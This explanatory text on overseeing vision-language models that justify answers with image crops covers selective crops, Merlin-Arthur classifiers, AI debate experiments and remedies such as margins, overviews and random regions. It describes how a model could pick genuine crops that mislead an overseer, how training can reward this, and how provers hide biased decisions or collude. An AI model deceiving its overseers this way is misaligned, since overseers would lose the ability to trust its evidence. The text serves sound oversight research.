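A vision-language model acting as overseer can also neglect the crop. The 2026 paper *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* studies judges that barely use the image they receive and favour the more informative answer. If the crop shows pump B's gauge but the answer describes pump A's in detail, such a judge might accept the answer because of that detail.

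Model judges can read crops when the task forces them to. GPT-4o agreed closely with people in the sufficiency test, where it had no proposed answer to approve. Deciding whether a crop shows an object is sometimes harder. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiment agreed only moderately with people about the models' own crops, some of which showed only part of the object.

A developer can build the same safeguard into the overseer's task:

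1. Give the overseer the question and the crop, without the model's answer, explanation or label for the crop.
2. Ask for an answer, and allow "I don't know".
3. Record that answer before revealing the model's, then compare the two.

The developer should also test the overseer on images whose contents are known, including black images, crops from the wrong part of the photograph, and crops that clearly show the answer. Black images alone are not enough, because CodeV handled them perfectly and would still have missed most of the objects in good crops.

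Suppose an overseer accepts 90% of answers when it has the real crops and 85% when it has black images. It would have given nearly all of those approvals without any evidence. A developer who finds this should replace the overseer or change its instructions, since better crops won't help an overseer that doesn't use them.

The same applies to a person who reads the model's statement that "the crop confirms the needle is in the red" and only glances at the crop. Judging by the published figures, DeepEyes would probably have written something similar if it had been given a black square instead.

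## How a genuine crop misleads by leaving out context

An overseer can confirm that a crop's pixels come from the panel photograph, read the dial without the model's help, and still reach the wrong verdict because the decisive detail lies outside the crop. A selective crop is an authentic crop that leaves out something that would change the overseer's verdict.

### What the rectangle can leave out

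Suppose the "disconnected" tag hangs to the right of pump A's gauge, between columns 1860 and 1940. A crop of the gauge that ends at column 1848 misses the tag by 12 pixels. The overseer reads the needle correctly, but the disconnected gauge isn't measuring the pressure in pump A. The overseer can't tell this from the crop, because its pixels would be the same if there were no tag.

A crop can also show the wrong object. Pump B's dial looks just like pump A's, so the overseer can't tell which one is shown unless the crop includes a label. The crop's coordinates help only if the overseer already knows where each pump's gauge is on the panel.

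A crop can also hide the size of what it shows. Suppose a photograph of a pump housing is 4,000 pixels wide and contains a dark line three pixels wide. If the photograph spans two metres, the line is 1.5 mm wide and could be a serious crack. If it spans 20 centimetres, the line is 0.15 mm wide and may be a scratch. The crop can look the same in both cases, and its coordinates don't reveal the scale because they are in pixels. A crop can also hide an object's position, which matters if, for instance, a lit lamp means "running" in the top row of a panel and "fault" in the row below.

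A very tight crop can make one thing look like another. Some pressure dials have a red zone at each end of the scale, one for too low and one for too high. A crop of 50 by 30 pixels around the needle's tip shows only a needle on a red background. An overseer who has just read that the pressure is too high will probably take this as confirmation, even if the needle is at the bottom of the scale.

Cropping a picture slightly more can suddenly make it unrecognisable. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution to find the smallest pieces in which at least half of the participants could still identify the object. One more small reduction to these pieces cut the share of people who recognised the object by 71 percentage points on average. The computer-vision models they tested lost only 14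 points on the same pieces, and the researchers concluded that people use visual features that those models lacked.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, objected that the pieces had been at the limit of what people could recognise, not what the models could. They had a neural network search the same photographs for the smallest pieces it could recognise itself. Its probability of the right answer fell by 99 percentage points at the last step. People and networks can therefore both fail abruptly, but on different pieces. A model might honestly send a crop that it can read easily but a person cannot.

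The network in that experiment was built to use only small patches of an image, and current models may fail at other points. Both experiments measured whether the viewer could identify the object and did not test for confident mistakes. An overseer who can't recognise anything in a crop can refuse to rely on it. The crop of the dial with two red zones is more dangerous because it looks clear.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate choices

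A model might leave the tag out because it failed to detect it, or it might detect the tag and end the crop just before it. The overseer receives the same pixels and coordinates either way, and cannot tell from them which happened.

Training could produce selective crops without the model planning them. If a developer rewards a model whenever an overseer accepts its answer, the model will earn more reward on questions it gets wrong when its crops happen to omit details that contradict its answer. Training would then make such crops more common.

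Even across many crops, a dishonest model and an honest one that overlooks details show much the same pattern, because both omit mostly details that contradict their answers. The dishonest model does this to protect its case. The honest model would have given a different answer if it had noticed the tag, so the tags missing from its crops also tend to be the ones that contradict it. A record that the model zoomed in on the tag and then submitted only the dial would be better evidence of intent, but an overseer who gets only the final crop doesn't have that record.

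Static telepathology is a medical example in which the sender has no apparent reason to mislead. A pathologist photographs selected areas of a tissue slide through a microscope and sends the pictures to a distant specialist, who can't move the slide to see the rest.

*Diagnostic accuracy of an international static-imaging telepathology consultation service* (Halliday et al., 1997) reviewed 171 such cases from six institutions in Arizona, Mexico and China. The specialists diagnosed 144 cases from the pictures and put off diagnosing the other 27 until they could get the glass slides or the results of special tests. Two pathologists later examined the slides for every case and agreed on a reference diagnosis.

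The specialists' diagnosis matched the reference in 127 of the 144 cases they diagnosed, or 88.2%. When only clinically important differences counted, it matched in 139. But they deferred another 27 cases, so they made a correct diagnosis in only 74.3% of all cases. The specialists probably avoided some errors by declining to answer, which an overseer who must accept or reject can't do.

Halliday and colleagues say that with still pictures, senders can choose the wrong areas and specialists tend to underestimate how complex a case is. Badly chosen areas therefore caused at most 17 wrong diagnoses, the number of mismatches.

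Results elsewhere vary widely. *Implementation and Validation of Telepathology Triage at Cancer Referral Center* reports 93% to 97% accuracy against glass slides in Rwanda, and warns that diagnoses from still images vary with image quality and with how well the sender sampled the tissue. In *Static telepathology in cancer institute of Tehran university*, Abdirad, Sarrafpour and Ghaderi-sohi (2006) describe 160 evaluated cases with an average of eight images each. Consultants reached a definite diagnosis in 88 cases and recommended further evaluation in 42, while the remaining 30 involved major discrepancies. A lower success rate is to be expected there, because the Tehran hospital sent cases that it could not settle itself. The senders in these studies were cooperating with the consultants, and a sender who wanted a particular diagnosis could presumably do more damage.

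### Which claims a crop can settle

A crop settles a claim if the claim is true of every original that could contain that crop. A crop that clearly shows a crack in something recognisable as the housing settles the claim that the housing is cracked, because nothing elsewhere in the photograph can make that claim false. A crop can settle the claim that the housing has no crack only if it shows the whole housing, because any hidden part might be cracked.

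| Claim | What crops can establish | What could still be outside them |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a crack" | one clear crop settles it | nothing that would change the verdict |
| "There are at least three cracks" | crops of three separate cracks settle it | nothing that would change the verdict |
| "There are exactly three cracks" | that there are at least three | a fourth crack |
| "This is the only crack" | that this crack exists | a second crack |
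| "This is the longest crack" | how long this one is in pixels | a longer one |
| "Pump A's needle is higher than pump B's" | both readings, if the crops include both dials and labels | the other dial, if the overseer gets only one |
| "There is no crack" | that the parts shown have no visible crack | a crack |

For the second claim, the overseer also needs each crop's coordinates, because otherwise the model could present the same crack three times in slightly different rectangles. The coordinates still won't show whether two crops contain separate cracks or two parts of one long crack.

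"Pump A's pressure is too high" is harder to settle with one crop than it sounds, because it requires that the dial belongs to pump A, that its needle is in the upper red zone, and that the reading is valid. The reading's validity depends on there being no tag, no broken glass and no notice elsewhere on the panel that the gauge is faulty. Many everyday claims also assume that something is absent, and an overseer should look for such assumptions before deciding whether a crop is enough.

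However, one crop can be enough to disprove a negative claim. A crop of the tag would overturn the answer about pump A, and a clear crop of a crack would disprove "there is no crack".

A dermatology study gives an idea of how much a chosen region can miss. *The Importance of a Full Clinical Examination* (Aldridge, Naysmith et al., 2013) followed 1,851 patients whom family doctors had referred to two Scottish hospitals, each for a particular suspicious lesion. Dermatologists examined that lesion and the rest of the patient's skin. Of the 38 melanomas they found, 24 were the referred lesion and 14 were elsewhere on the body.

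In 10 of those 14 cases, the referred lesion was not malignant. A specialist who saw only a photograph of that lesion could have judged it correctly and still sent the patient home with an undetected melanoma. Four of the 14 melanomas were probably in view when the family doctor looked at the lesion they referred. Aldridge and colleagues conclude that the referring doctors could not reliably pick the most important lesion.

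The dermatologists found a melanoma elsewhere in only about 1 in 132 patients, but that is because melanoma is rare. The photograph would have given the specialist very little information about the rest of the skin. A larger study, *Identification of Incidental Skin Cancers Among Adults Referred to Dermatologists*, found that 25 of 215 melanomas were outside the referred lesion, a smaller share. For basal cell carcinoma, a more common skin cancer, the figure was 197 of 570.

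The surrounding skin can also change how a doctor reads the lesion. Dermatologists look for an "ugly duckling", a mole that differs from the patient's other moles. A close-up of one mole can't show whether it is unusual for that patient.

### The arithmetic of a chosen crop

A single crop can establish that there is a crack, but only if it shows the crack clearly. Many crops are less clear, and then it matters who chose them and how many places they chose from.

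Suppose a photograph of a metal surface divides into 150 regions. A region of sound metal has a 0.02 chance of looking cracked, because of a scratch or a shadow, and the regions are independent of one another. The chance that all 150 look sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself 150 times, so the chance that at least one looks cracked is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

A model trying to make a sound surface look cracked will therefore find a suitable crop 95% of the time, and on average it will have three to choose from.

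A likelihood ratio, the same measure as for models' claims to see an object, divides the chance of the evidence if a claim is true by its chance if the claim is false. Assume that a real crack always shows:

- If the overseer names the region where a crack would be before anyone looks, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50.
- If the model searches the whole surface and picks the region, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05.

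Suppose the overseer initially puts the chance of a crack at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. A crop that multiplies those odds by 50 raises the chance to about 85%, while one that multiplies them by 1.05 raises it to about 10.5%, even though the two crops could have exactly the same pixels.

For n regions and a chance p that a sound one looks cracked, the likelihood ratio of a chosen crop is:

1 ÷ (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

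| Regions to choose from | Chance that a sound surface has a region that looks cracked | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 50 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 150 | 95% | 1.05 |

Clearer crops are much stronger evidence. If only one in 10,000 regions of sound metal looks as convincing as the crop, a sound surface of 150 regions will contain such a region about 1.5% of the time. The ratio is then 67, which is strong evidence even though the model chose the crop. The ratio would have been 10,000 for a region fixed in advance, so letting the model choose among 150 regions weakens the evidence by a factor of about 150.

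Several ambiguous crops are still weak evidence of a crack. A sound surface has at least three regions that look cracked about 58% of the time. A surface with one real crack, confined to a single region, has at least three such regions about 80% of the time, because at least two sound regions often look cracked as well. Three chosen crops therefore give a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 in favor of a real crack.

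A single crop is even weaker evidence that there is no crack. If the overseer picks one region at random, it looks sound 98% of the time on a sound surface and 97.3% of the time on a surface with one cracked region, a ratio of 1.007. If the model picks the region, the ratio is almost exactly 1, because nearly any surface has some region that looks sound.

The calculations depend heavily on scratches occurring independently across regions. If 2% of sound surfaces have scratches all over and the rest have none, a misleading crop can be taken from only 2% of them, and the ratio for a chosen crop goes back up to 50. Real surfaces probably fall in between, since a worn part tends to have several scratches. To use this arithmetic, an overseer needs to know how often a whole sound surface contains at least one convincing false crack. They can't work this out from the error rate for single regions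 alone.

### The Merlin-Arthur classifier

That rate is hard to know in advance, but a developer can measure something close to it by having an adversary look for misleading regions. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) builds a classifier around this idea. The classifier is named after a protocol in theoretical computer science in which Merlin, a powerful but untrusted prover, tries to convince Arthur, a verifier with limited resources.

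The classifier involves three players:

- Merlin sees the whole image and sends Arthur a piece of it, chosen to make Arthur name the correct class.
- Morgana also sees the whole image and sends a piece of it, chosen to make Arthur name the wrong class.
- Arthur sees one piece at a time without knowing who sent it. He names a class or answers "don't know".

Merlin and Morgana can only send pixels from the image, so the only way to deceive Arthur is to choose which pixels he sees. Arthur is a neural network, and the other two can be neural networks or search procedures.

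Completeness is the probability that Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's piece. Soundness is the probability that Morgana's piece does not lead him to name a wrong class. Answering "don't know" lowers completeness but not soundness. A developer can estimate both probabilities on test images.

Morgana is included to stop Merlin and Arthur from developing a private code. Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and the images in both contain sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea whenever the image shows a boat and a patch of sky whenever it shows an island. Arthur would then classify every image correctly from authentic patches that reveal nothing about the class. A person shown the patch of sea as an explanation would learn only that the image contains sea.

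Morgana can exploit this code by sending a crop of sky from an image of a boat. Arthur does best to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin then has to send a feature that appears in only one class, such as part of a hull. Anil and colleagues trained their verifier with a cooperative prover and no adversary like Morgana, and it later accepted every false claim.

### What the min-max theorem guarantees

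Wäldchen and colleagues measure how informative a piece is by its precision. Among all images that contain the piece, precision is the share that have the same class as the image it came from. If sea is equally common in both classes, a patch of sea has a precision of 0.5.

Let E be the set of images on which Arthur fails, either because Merlin's piece doesn't lead him to the correct class or because Morgana's leads him to the wrong one. For a given Merlin M, define:

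ε = min over A of max over M̂ of P(x ∈ E)

Here A is Arthur's rule, M̂ is Morgana's strategy and x is a random image. Arthur adopts the rule that does best against the strongest possible Morgana, and ε is the share of images on which he still fails. By the theorem, there is a set of images, D′, that makes up at least 1 − ε of the whole and on which Merlin's pieces have an average precision of 1. Each piece therefore completely determines the class within D′.

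Let D′ be the set of images on which Arthur doesn't fail. If Merlin sends a piece of a boat image in D′, Arthur says "boat". No island image in D′ can contain the same piece, because the strongest Morgana could send it from there. Arthur sees only the piece, so he would wrongly say "boat" again, and the island image would not be in D′.

The theorem does not cover the images outside D′, which can matter a great deal. The paper illustrates this with 14 images in two classes. In one class, six images each contain a different fish, and the seventh contains six pieces of fruit. In the other class, six images each contain one of those pieces of fruit, and the seventh contains all six fish.

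Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second, and Arthur accepts each as proof of the class. This strategy fails only on the two crowded images, so ε is 2/14, or 1/7. But any particular fish appears in exactly one image of each class, so its precision is 0.5, and a person who learns only that an image contains that fish can do no better than guess the image's class.

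Something similar could happen on a panel with six gauges, where each needle goes into the red when its pump has a fault and all six do during a self-test. Suppose a collection has six photographs of faults, one for each gauge, and one photograph of a self-test. The rule "a needle in the red means a fault" is wrong for only one of the seven photographs. But a tight crop of the third gauge in the red would match two of them, the one of that gauge's fault and the one of the self-test.

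### What the guarantee needs

No real Morgana can search every possible piece of a large image. A second theorem therefore covers imperfect players, and it applies to all the images instead of a favourable subset:

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s ÷ (1 − ε_c + kε_s/B), where k = κ/α

- ε_c is the share of images that Arthur fails to classify correctly from Merlin's piece, in whichever class is worse.
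- ε_s is the share on which Morgana makes him name the wrong class, again in the worse class.
- B is the size of the commoner class divided by the size of the rarer one.
- κ measures how much more a set of pieces bunches together in the images of one class than in those of the other. In the fish and fruit example it is 6.
- α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on images that contain pieces Merlin uses. It is 1 if she does as well as he does.

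Suppose the classes are the same size, ε_c is 5% and ε_s is 1%. Average precision is then at least 0.94 if k is 1, 0.89 if k is 6, and 0.44 if k is 100. The last guarantee is useless because uninformative pieces already have a precision of 0.5.

The bound therefore depends on two quantities that a developer usually doesn't know. The only general limit in the paper is that κ can't exceed the largest number of possible pieces in one image. A 200-by-120-pixel rectangle fits into the panel photograph in about 11 million positions, so that limit gives no useful guarantee. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ stays small in practice and suggest that Merlin would have difficulty finding a bad set of pieces even if a dataset contains one, but they prove neither point.

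A low α is the more practical worry. An auditor who tests Arthur with a weak Morgana may measure excellent soundness only because Morgana failed to find the misleading pieces. If she succeeds a tenth as often as Merlin, α is 0.1, and any error she causes counts ten times as much in the bound. The auditor needs to know α to make this correction.

Precision is also an average over many images. If it is 0.98, the paper's results guarantee a precision above 0.9 for the pieces from at least 80% of images, with no such guarantee for the rest. In the panel example, a skilled Morgana would send a tight crop of the dial from photographs in which the gauge is disconnected. If such photographs were common, Arthur would learn to reject any crop that left out the place where a tag might hang. If only one photograph in a thousand had a tag, accepting dial-only crops would barely affect his soundness.

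The guarantee also requires Arthur to judge each piece separately. The paper constructs a set of images that he can classify perfectly from uninformative pieces if he sees Merlin's and Morgana's together, so the guarantee does not extend to debate without further conditions.

The researchers tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, which are simple enough for the same piece to occur in several images. One piece that Merlin took from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The measured precision was always above the bound, slightly for large pieces and by much more for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on identifying one of the two digits.

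They also used census records instead of images to test whether Merlin could hide a biased decision. They trained the system to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one fact about each person, and penalised it for revealing sex. Without Morgana's influence in training, Merlin learned to send "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and Arthur continued to discriminate. When the researchers required at least 90% soundness, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A larger penalty made Merlin hide sex again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination no longer worked.

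This result depended on first removing marital status and relationship from the records. Both correlate strongly with a person's sex, so Merlin could use them to communicate it when they were available. Although Morgana can break a code that Merlin and Arthur invent, she can't remove a correlation already in the data.

### From pixels to concepts

Larger images are much harder for the three players. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original work, compares the pixel version with one in which Merlin and Morgana choose from a list of concepts. For photographs, the list is a fixed vocabulary from image captions, and a model called CLIP scores how well each concept matches the image. Merlin and Morgana each send Arthur the scores for 32 concepts.

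| Images | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3, computer-drawn shapes | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 98.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, tiny photographs in 100 classes | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | over 99.9% |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.9% |
| COCOLogic, photographs with complex class rules | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 97.9% |

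The pixel version's high soundness on photographs is not much of an achievement, because an Arthur who always answered "don't know" would score 100% on soundness and zero on completeness. The pixel version also started from a smaller pretrained network than the standard classifier in the comparison, so a stronger network might narrow the gap. Even so, 15.3% suggests that the original method would not work well on the panel photograph without changes.

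An overseer who receives the concepts "coffee" and "mug" has a model's description of the image but no pixels to check, a problem that authentic crops had solved. If CLIP gives a high score to a mug that isn't there, Merlin and Morgana both use the same wrong score, and the error won't show up in the soundness figure.

Turan and colleagues acknowledge that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and they treat the bound as a motivation for the method instead of something they measured. They also report that training three players together is less stable and takes more computation than training a simple classifier on the same concepts.

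The training images themselves can mislead, as one of their tests shows. In CLEVR-Hans3, features such as the colour grey can occur together with a class in training but not in the final test. When every training image had such a shortcut, the concept version scored 99.4% on images with the shortcut and 94.2% on images without it. Adding 5% of images without the shortcut to the training data raised the score on such images to 98.9%. Likewise, if none of the panel photographs used for training showed a disconnected gauge, Morgana would have nothing to exploit, and Arthur would accept any crop of pump A's needle in the red.

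## Ways to expose what a crop leaves out

The "disconnected" tag is 12 pixels to the right of the crop of pump A's gauge, so a slightly wider crop would have shown it.

### A wider margin

A crop tool can add a margin to every request. If it extends each rectangle by half its width on the left and right, and by half its height above and below, the request for the gauge becomes (1548, 840, 1948, 1080). The crop grows to 400 by 240 pixels and reaches past the tag, which ends at column 1940. Extending each side by m times the crop's width or height multiplies the area by (1 + 2m)², so this margin quadruples the number of pixels, and a margin of the crop's full width and height would multiply it by nine.

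A model that can predict the added margin can work around it. If it requests only the middle of the dial, (1698, 930, 1798, 990), adding the margin produces exactly the old crop, without the tag. A minimum crop size prevents this, but the model can then shift the rectangle left until the dial sits against the right-hand edge. The overseer can at least see that the dial touches the edge, and should ask to see what lies beyond the edge of a crop whenever something important touches it.

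Including a margin around the object works best for showing things attached to it, such as labels, tags and the units on a scale. No reasonable margin would include a notice at the far end of an instrument panel that every gauge is in test mode.

### An overview with the crop's place marked

An overview shows the whole photograph at low resolution. If the overview measures 1000 by 750 pixels, the tool can draw an outline of 50 by 30 pixels where the crop came from. The overseer can then see which of the two dials the crop shows, how large that dial is compared with the panel, and roughly what surrounds it. The tag's lettering will probably be unreadable, but the overseer can see a pale shape beside the gauge and ask for a crop of it.

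The overview is mainly useful for deciding where to look next. It is poor evidence that nothing is there, because shrinking an image makes small details fainter. If each overview pixel averages a 4-by-4 block of pixels, a one-pixel-wide crack with a brightness of 40, on metal with a brightness of 200, appears with a brightness of 160 and could be mistaken for a smudge. If the scan were 100,000 pixels wide and the overview stayed the same width, the entire tag would be narrower than one overview pixel.

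The trusted crop tool should make the overview too, since a model that made its own could leave out the tag. The tool should also supply a copy without the outline, in case the outline covers something.

### Regions the overseer chooses

An overseer who can send requests straight to the tool no longer depends on the model's choice of evidence. For the pump question, the overseer might proceed as follows:

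1. Read the model's answer and look at its crop.
2. List what would make the answer wrong, such as a tag, a cracked glass or the other pump's label.
3. Ask the tool for the places where those things would be.
4. Withhold a verdict until the crops arrive.

The fourth step requires the option to defer, which the telepathology specialists had but many overseers don't.

The second step is the weak one because people ask only about problems they can think of. Someone who has never worked with this panel may not know that a lit lamp in the corner means the gauges are off.

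If the overseer is a model limited only by the size of its input, nobody needs to choose a crop, because the model can view the whole image in blocks. The panel photograph divides into 48 blocks of 500 by 500 pixels. With one token per 28-by-28-pixel patch, they come to 15,552 tokens, or about six cents at the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The scan with 40,000 such blocks would cost about $52, and the overseer could still overlook something in one of them.

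### Random regions

Random regions need no knowledge of the panel. Suppose an image divides into 36 cells, and 3 of them contain something that contradicts the answer. There are 58,905 ways to pick 4 cells, and 40,920 of them avoid all three, so the chance of hitting at least one is:

1 − 40,920/58,905 ≈ 30.5%

| Random cells shown | Chance of a hit, contradiction in 3 of 36 cells | Chance of a hit, contradiction in 1 of 36 cells |
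|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.5% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 54.1% | 22.2% |
| 12 | 71.7% | 33.3% |
| 18 | 88.6% | 50.0% |
| 23 | 96.0% | 63.9% |

Random regions are good for finding widespread problems, such as rust, but not a single tag. If the tag lies within one of the panel's 48 blocks, four random blocks include it 8.3% of the time.

Random blocks are more useful against a system that habitually omits things. If it hides one such tag in each of 20 photographs, four random blocks from each will reveal at least one tag about 82% of the time. That is enough to show a developer that something is wrong, but too late to help with most of the 20 answers.

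The model must commit to its answer and its crop before anyone draws the random regions. Otherwise it could check which regions the overseer will see and choose an answer that those regions don't contradict.

### A second party who sees the original

A second model or a person can search the whole photograph for anything that undermines the answer, such as the tag, and show the overseer a crop of it.

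Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the difference in the language of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are to solve or check. With H as the overseer's decision on a question q, the two cases are:

- one party: there is an x for which H(q, x) accepts
- two parties: there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts

Here x is the first model's evidence and y is the reply. On the panel, some crop of the dial will persuade the overseer that pump A's pressure is too high, which meets the first condition. That crop fails the second condition because replying with a crop of the tag changes the verdict.

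The first model should also be able to respond. The tag might belong to pump B's gauge, in which case the second party's crop is also selective, and a wider crop showing where the tag's string leads would settle the matter. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed, the two sides take turns until neither expects to change the judge's mind. Debate relies on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

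A second party doesn't help if it also misses the tag, which is more likely when both models come from the same developer. It could also collude with the first party, or persuade the overseer with a crop that looks alarming but is irrelevant.

The table gives the input each remedy requires on the panel, using Claude's high-resolution tier.

| Evidence | Tokens | What the overseer learns about the tag |
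|---|---|---|
| Original crop | 40 | nothing |
| Crop with the wider margin | 135 | its wording |
| Overview | 972 | that something is hanging there |
| One block the overseer requests | 324 | its wording, if the overseer thinks to look there |
| Four random blocks | 1,296 | its wording, about one time in 12 |
| Second model with the photograph | 4,740, plus its crops | its wording, if the second model notices it |

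All of these methods are cheap for one photograph, and even the second model costs only about two cents. The main reason to withhold a wider view on a panel like this is therefore usually privacy.

### When privacy rules forbid a wider view

When a rule protects only certain parts of a photograph, such as the worker's face and the customer screen, all the remedies are still available with those parts blacked out. The trusted tool should black them out and leave the black areas visible, so that the overseer knows where evidence could be missing.

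A stricter rule may let the overseer see only the gauge, which excludes margins, overviews and extra regions, whoever chooses them. The remaining option is to put narrow questions to someone who is allowed to see the photograph, such as "Is there a tag or notice attached to pump A's gauge?" This could be an employee bound by the same rule or a second model running inside the organisation. The overseer should keep the questions neutral, and has to trust whoever replies.

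Even yes-or-no answers leak information. Each one carries at most one bit, but 20 of them could in principle identify one person in a million, so the rule should also limit the number of questions.

If nobody suitable can answer, the overseer can still accept that the needle is in the red, but has no evidence that the gauge is connected.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They trained it in advance on random pixels from the digits' strokes. It then identified 59.4% of digits from six such pixels and 48.2% from four.

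The debate worked as follows:

1. Both players saw the whole digit, and each named the digit it would argue for. One was honest and the other was a liar.
2. They took turns revealing one stroke pixel each, until the judge had six (or four).
3. The judge scored the two named digits, and the higher score won.

The players could not alter pixels, so the liar could deceive the judge only by choosing which ones to reveal. Each player chose its moves with a search rather than a trained network. The search simulated 10,000 continuations per turn and used the judge to evaluate the results. The liar tried all nine wrong digits on every image and won if any of them fooled the judge.

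| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar not tied to one digit | Honest wins, both digits named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The accuracies usually cited for this experiment, 59.4% without debate and 88.9% with it, come from different tasks. The judge chose among ten digits when shown random pixels, but between only two in the debate. The third column is a fairer comparison, because there the judge again considered all ten digits and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. On that basis, six-pixel debate raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, which is still substantial given that the liar picked half the evidence.

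OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account of the work, offers the explanation that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that support a lie. In its example, the digit is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share, and the honest player answers with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

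Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only stroke pixels, so an honest player could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. When overseers see only crops, a second party therefore needs to be able to show empty places, such as a bracket with no cable in it, as well as objects.

### Cats, dogs and one truthful pixel

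Irving and colleagues also built a website for a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it has to decide which it is. The players can tell the judge anything, true or false, and can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each player may also reveal one pixel per game, which the website guarantees is genuine.

In the paper's example, Alice says truthfully that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to invent something about those places too, and eventually he makes a claim that Alice can refute by revealing her pixel.

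One pixel is enough because the players rarely need to reveal it. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so the judge can take his silence as agreement. Alice's rectangle is only a set of coordinates, which normally proves nothing to someone without the image, but here Bob can see the image and has a reason to challenge a false description.

The same idea could help under a privacy rule that limits how much of a photograph an overseer may see. Two models could argue about dozens of places on the panel and reveal only the one they still disagree about. This would fail if one model missed the other's false claim, or if the disputed place were the protected one.

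These methods depend on the revealed evidence being genuine. Irving and colleagues compare debate without such evidence to arguing over how a coin landed when nobody ever shows the coin. They report that lying was extremely difficult in their image game, but they played it only informally and published no win rates. OpenAI adds that it usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar, because people struggle to invent a detailed lie quickly. A language model might not have that difficulty.

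### Would a single adviser have done as well?

The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels, but not with consultancy, where a single adviser picks all the evidence. In 2026, researchers made that comparison using a similar game. They divided each small image into 36 cells and showed a judge four of the cells. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (FashionMNIST) and everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10). Each collection also had a "whitened" version, which removed the simplest statistical differences between the classes.

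The consultant named a class and chose all four cells. In the debates, one player named a class, and an opponent who wanted the judge to doubt that class chose two of the four cells. The researchers varied the players' strength by having them pick at random from a shorter or longer list of their best options. At full strength a player always took the best option, and at zero strength it picked cells at random.

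A consultant of zero strength still names its class sensibly, by taking the one that the judge would favour on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. The table compares this answer with full-strength players' answers. All of them face a fixed judge that the researchers trained on random cells.

| Images | Judge alone, one random set | Answer from averaging all sets | Strongest consultant's answer | Strongest debater's answer, four turns |
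|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the consultant grew stronger, its answers lost between 3.1 and 22.8 points of accuracy because it got better at finding rare sets of cells that made the judge confident in a wrong class. In a debate, the opponent largely prevented this, so the debaters' answers stayed about as accurate as averaging. Even at the strength that suited debate best, with both sides equally strong, debate beat averaging by at most 2.9 points.

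This makes the 2018 result look less impressive. The judge's accuracy on one random draw was a weak baseline, since a player who sees the whole image can beat it by a wide margin on MNIST without any opponent. Debate probably helped in 2018 for much the same reason, by keeping a strong player away from misleading evidence. That is useful, but it falls short of the theory's claim that argument can lead a weak judge to answers it could not otherwise check.

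### Judges who know that someone chose the evidence

A judge trained on random cells treats chosen cells as if they were random, like an overseer who forgets that the model picked the crop. The researchers therefore also trained judges on the cells each set-up produced, with the true class as the target.

Debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy with such judges. When the judge could see which class the first player claimed, the best debate on MNIST reached 94.1% and consultancy reached 94.4%. The best debate was 0.8 points ahead on whitened FashionMNIST and about one point ahead on CIFAR-10, though the researchers estimate that the CIFAR-10 difference is not statistically significant.

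These judges had mostly learned to believe the claim, but they caught enough lies to make lying a poor strategy. They made little use of the contest between the players. On MNIST, hiding which player had shown each cell lowered the best debate result by only 0.3 points.

In one version, the opponent had to name a class before showing any cells, and it could name the same class as the first player. When it did, neither side gained anything by showing informative cells. The debaters' answer was right 93.8% of the time, but a judge who saw only the cells was right 58.4% of the time, slightly less often than with random cells. Having the opponent name its class after all the cells have been shown avoids this problem.

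In the other failure, the researchers trained judges only to say whether the first player's claim was correct. With ten of the 13 judges, the accuracy of the players' answers fell to about 10%, no better than chance. Asking the judge to give a probability for each possible answer worked much better. A developer who trains a model to accept or reject answers could run into the same problem.

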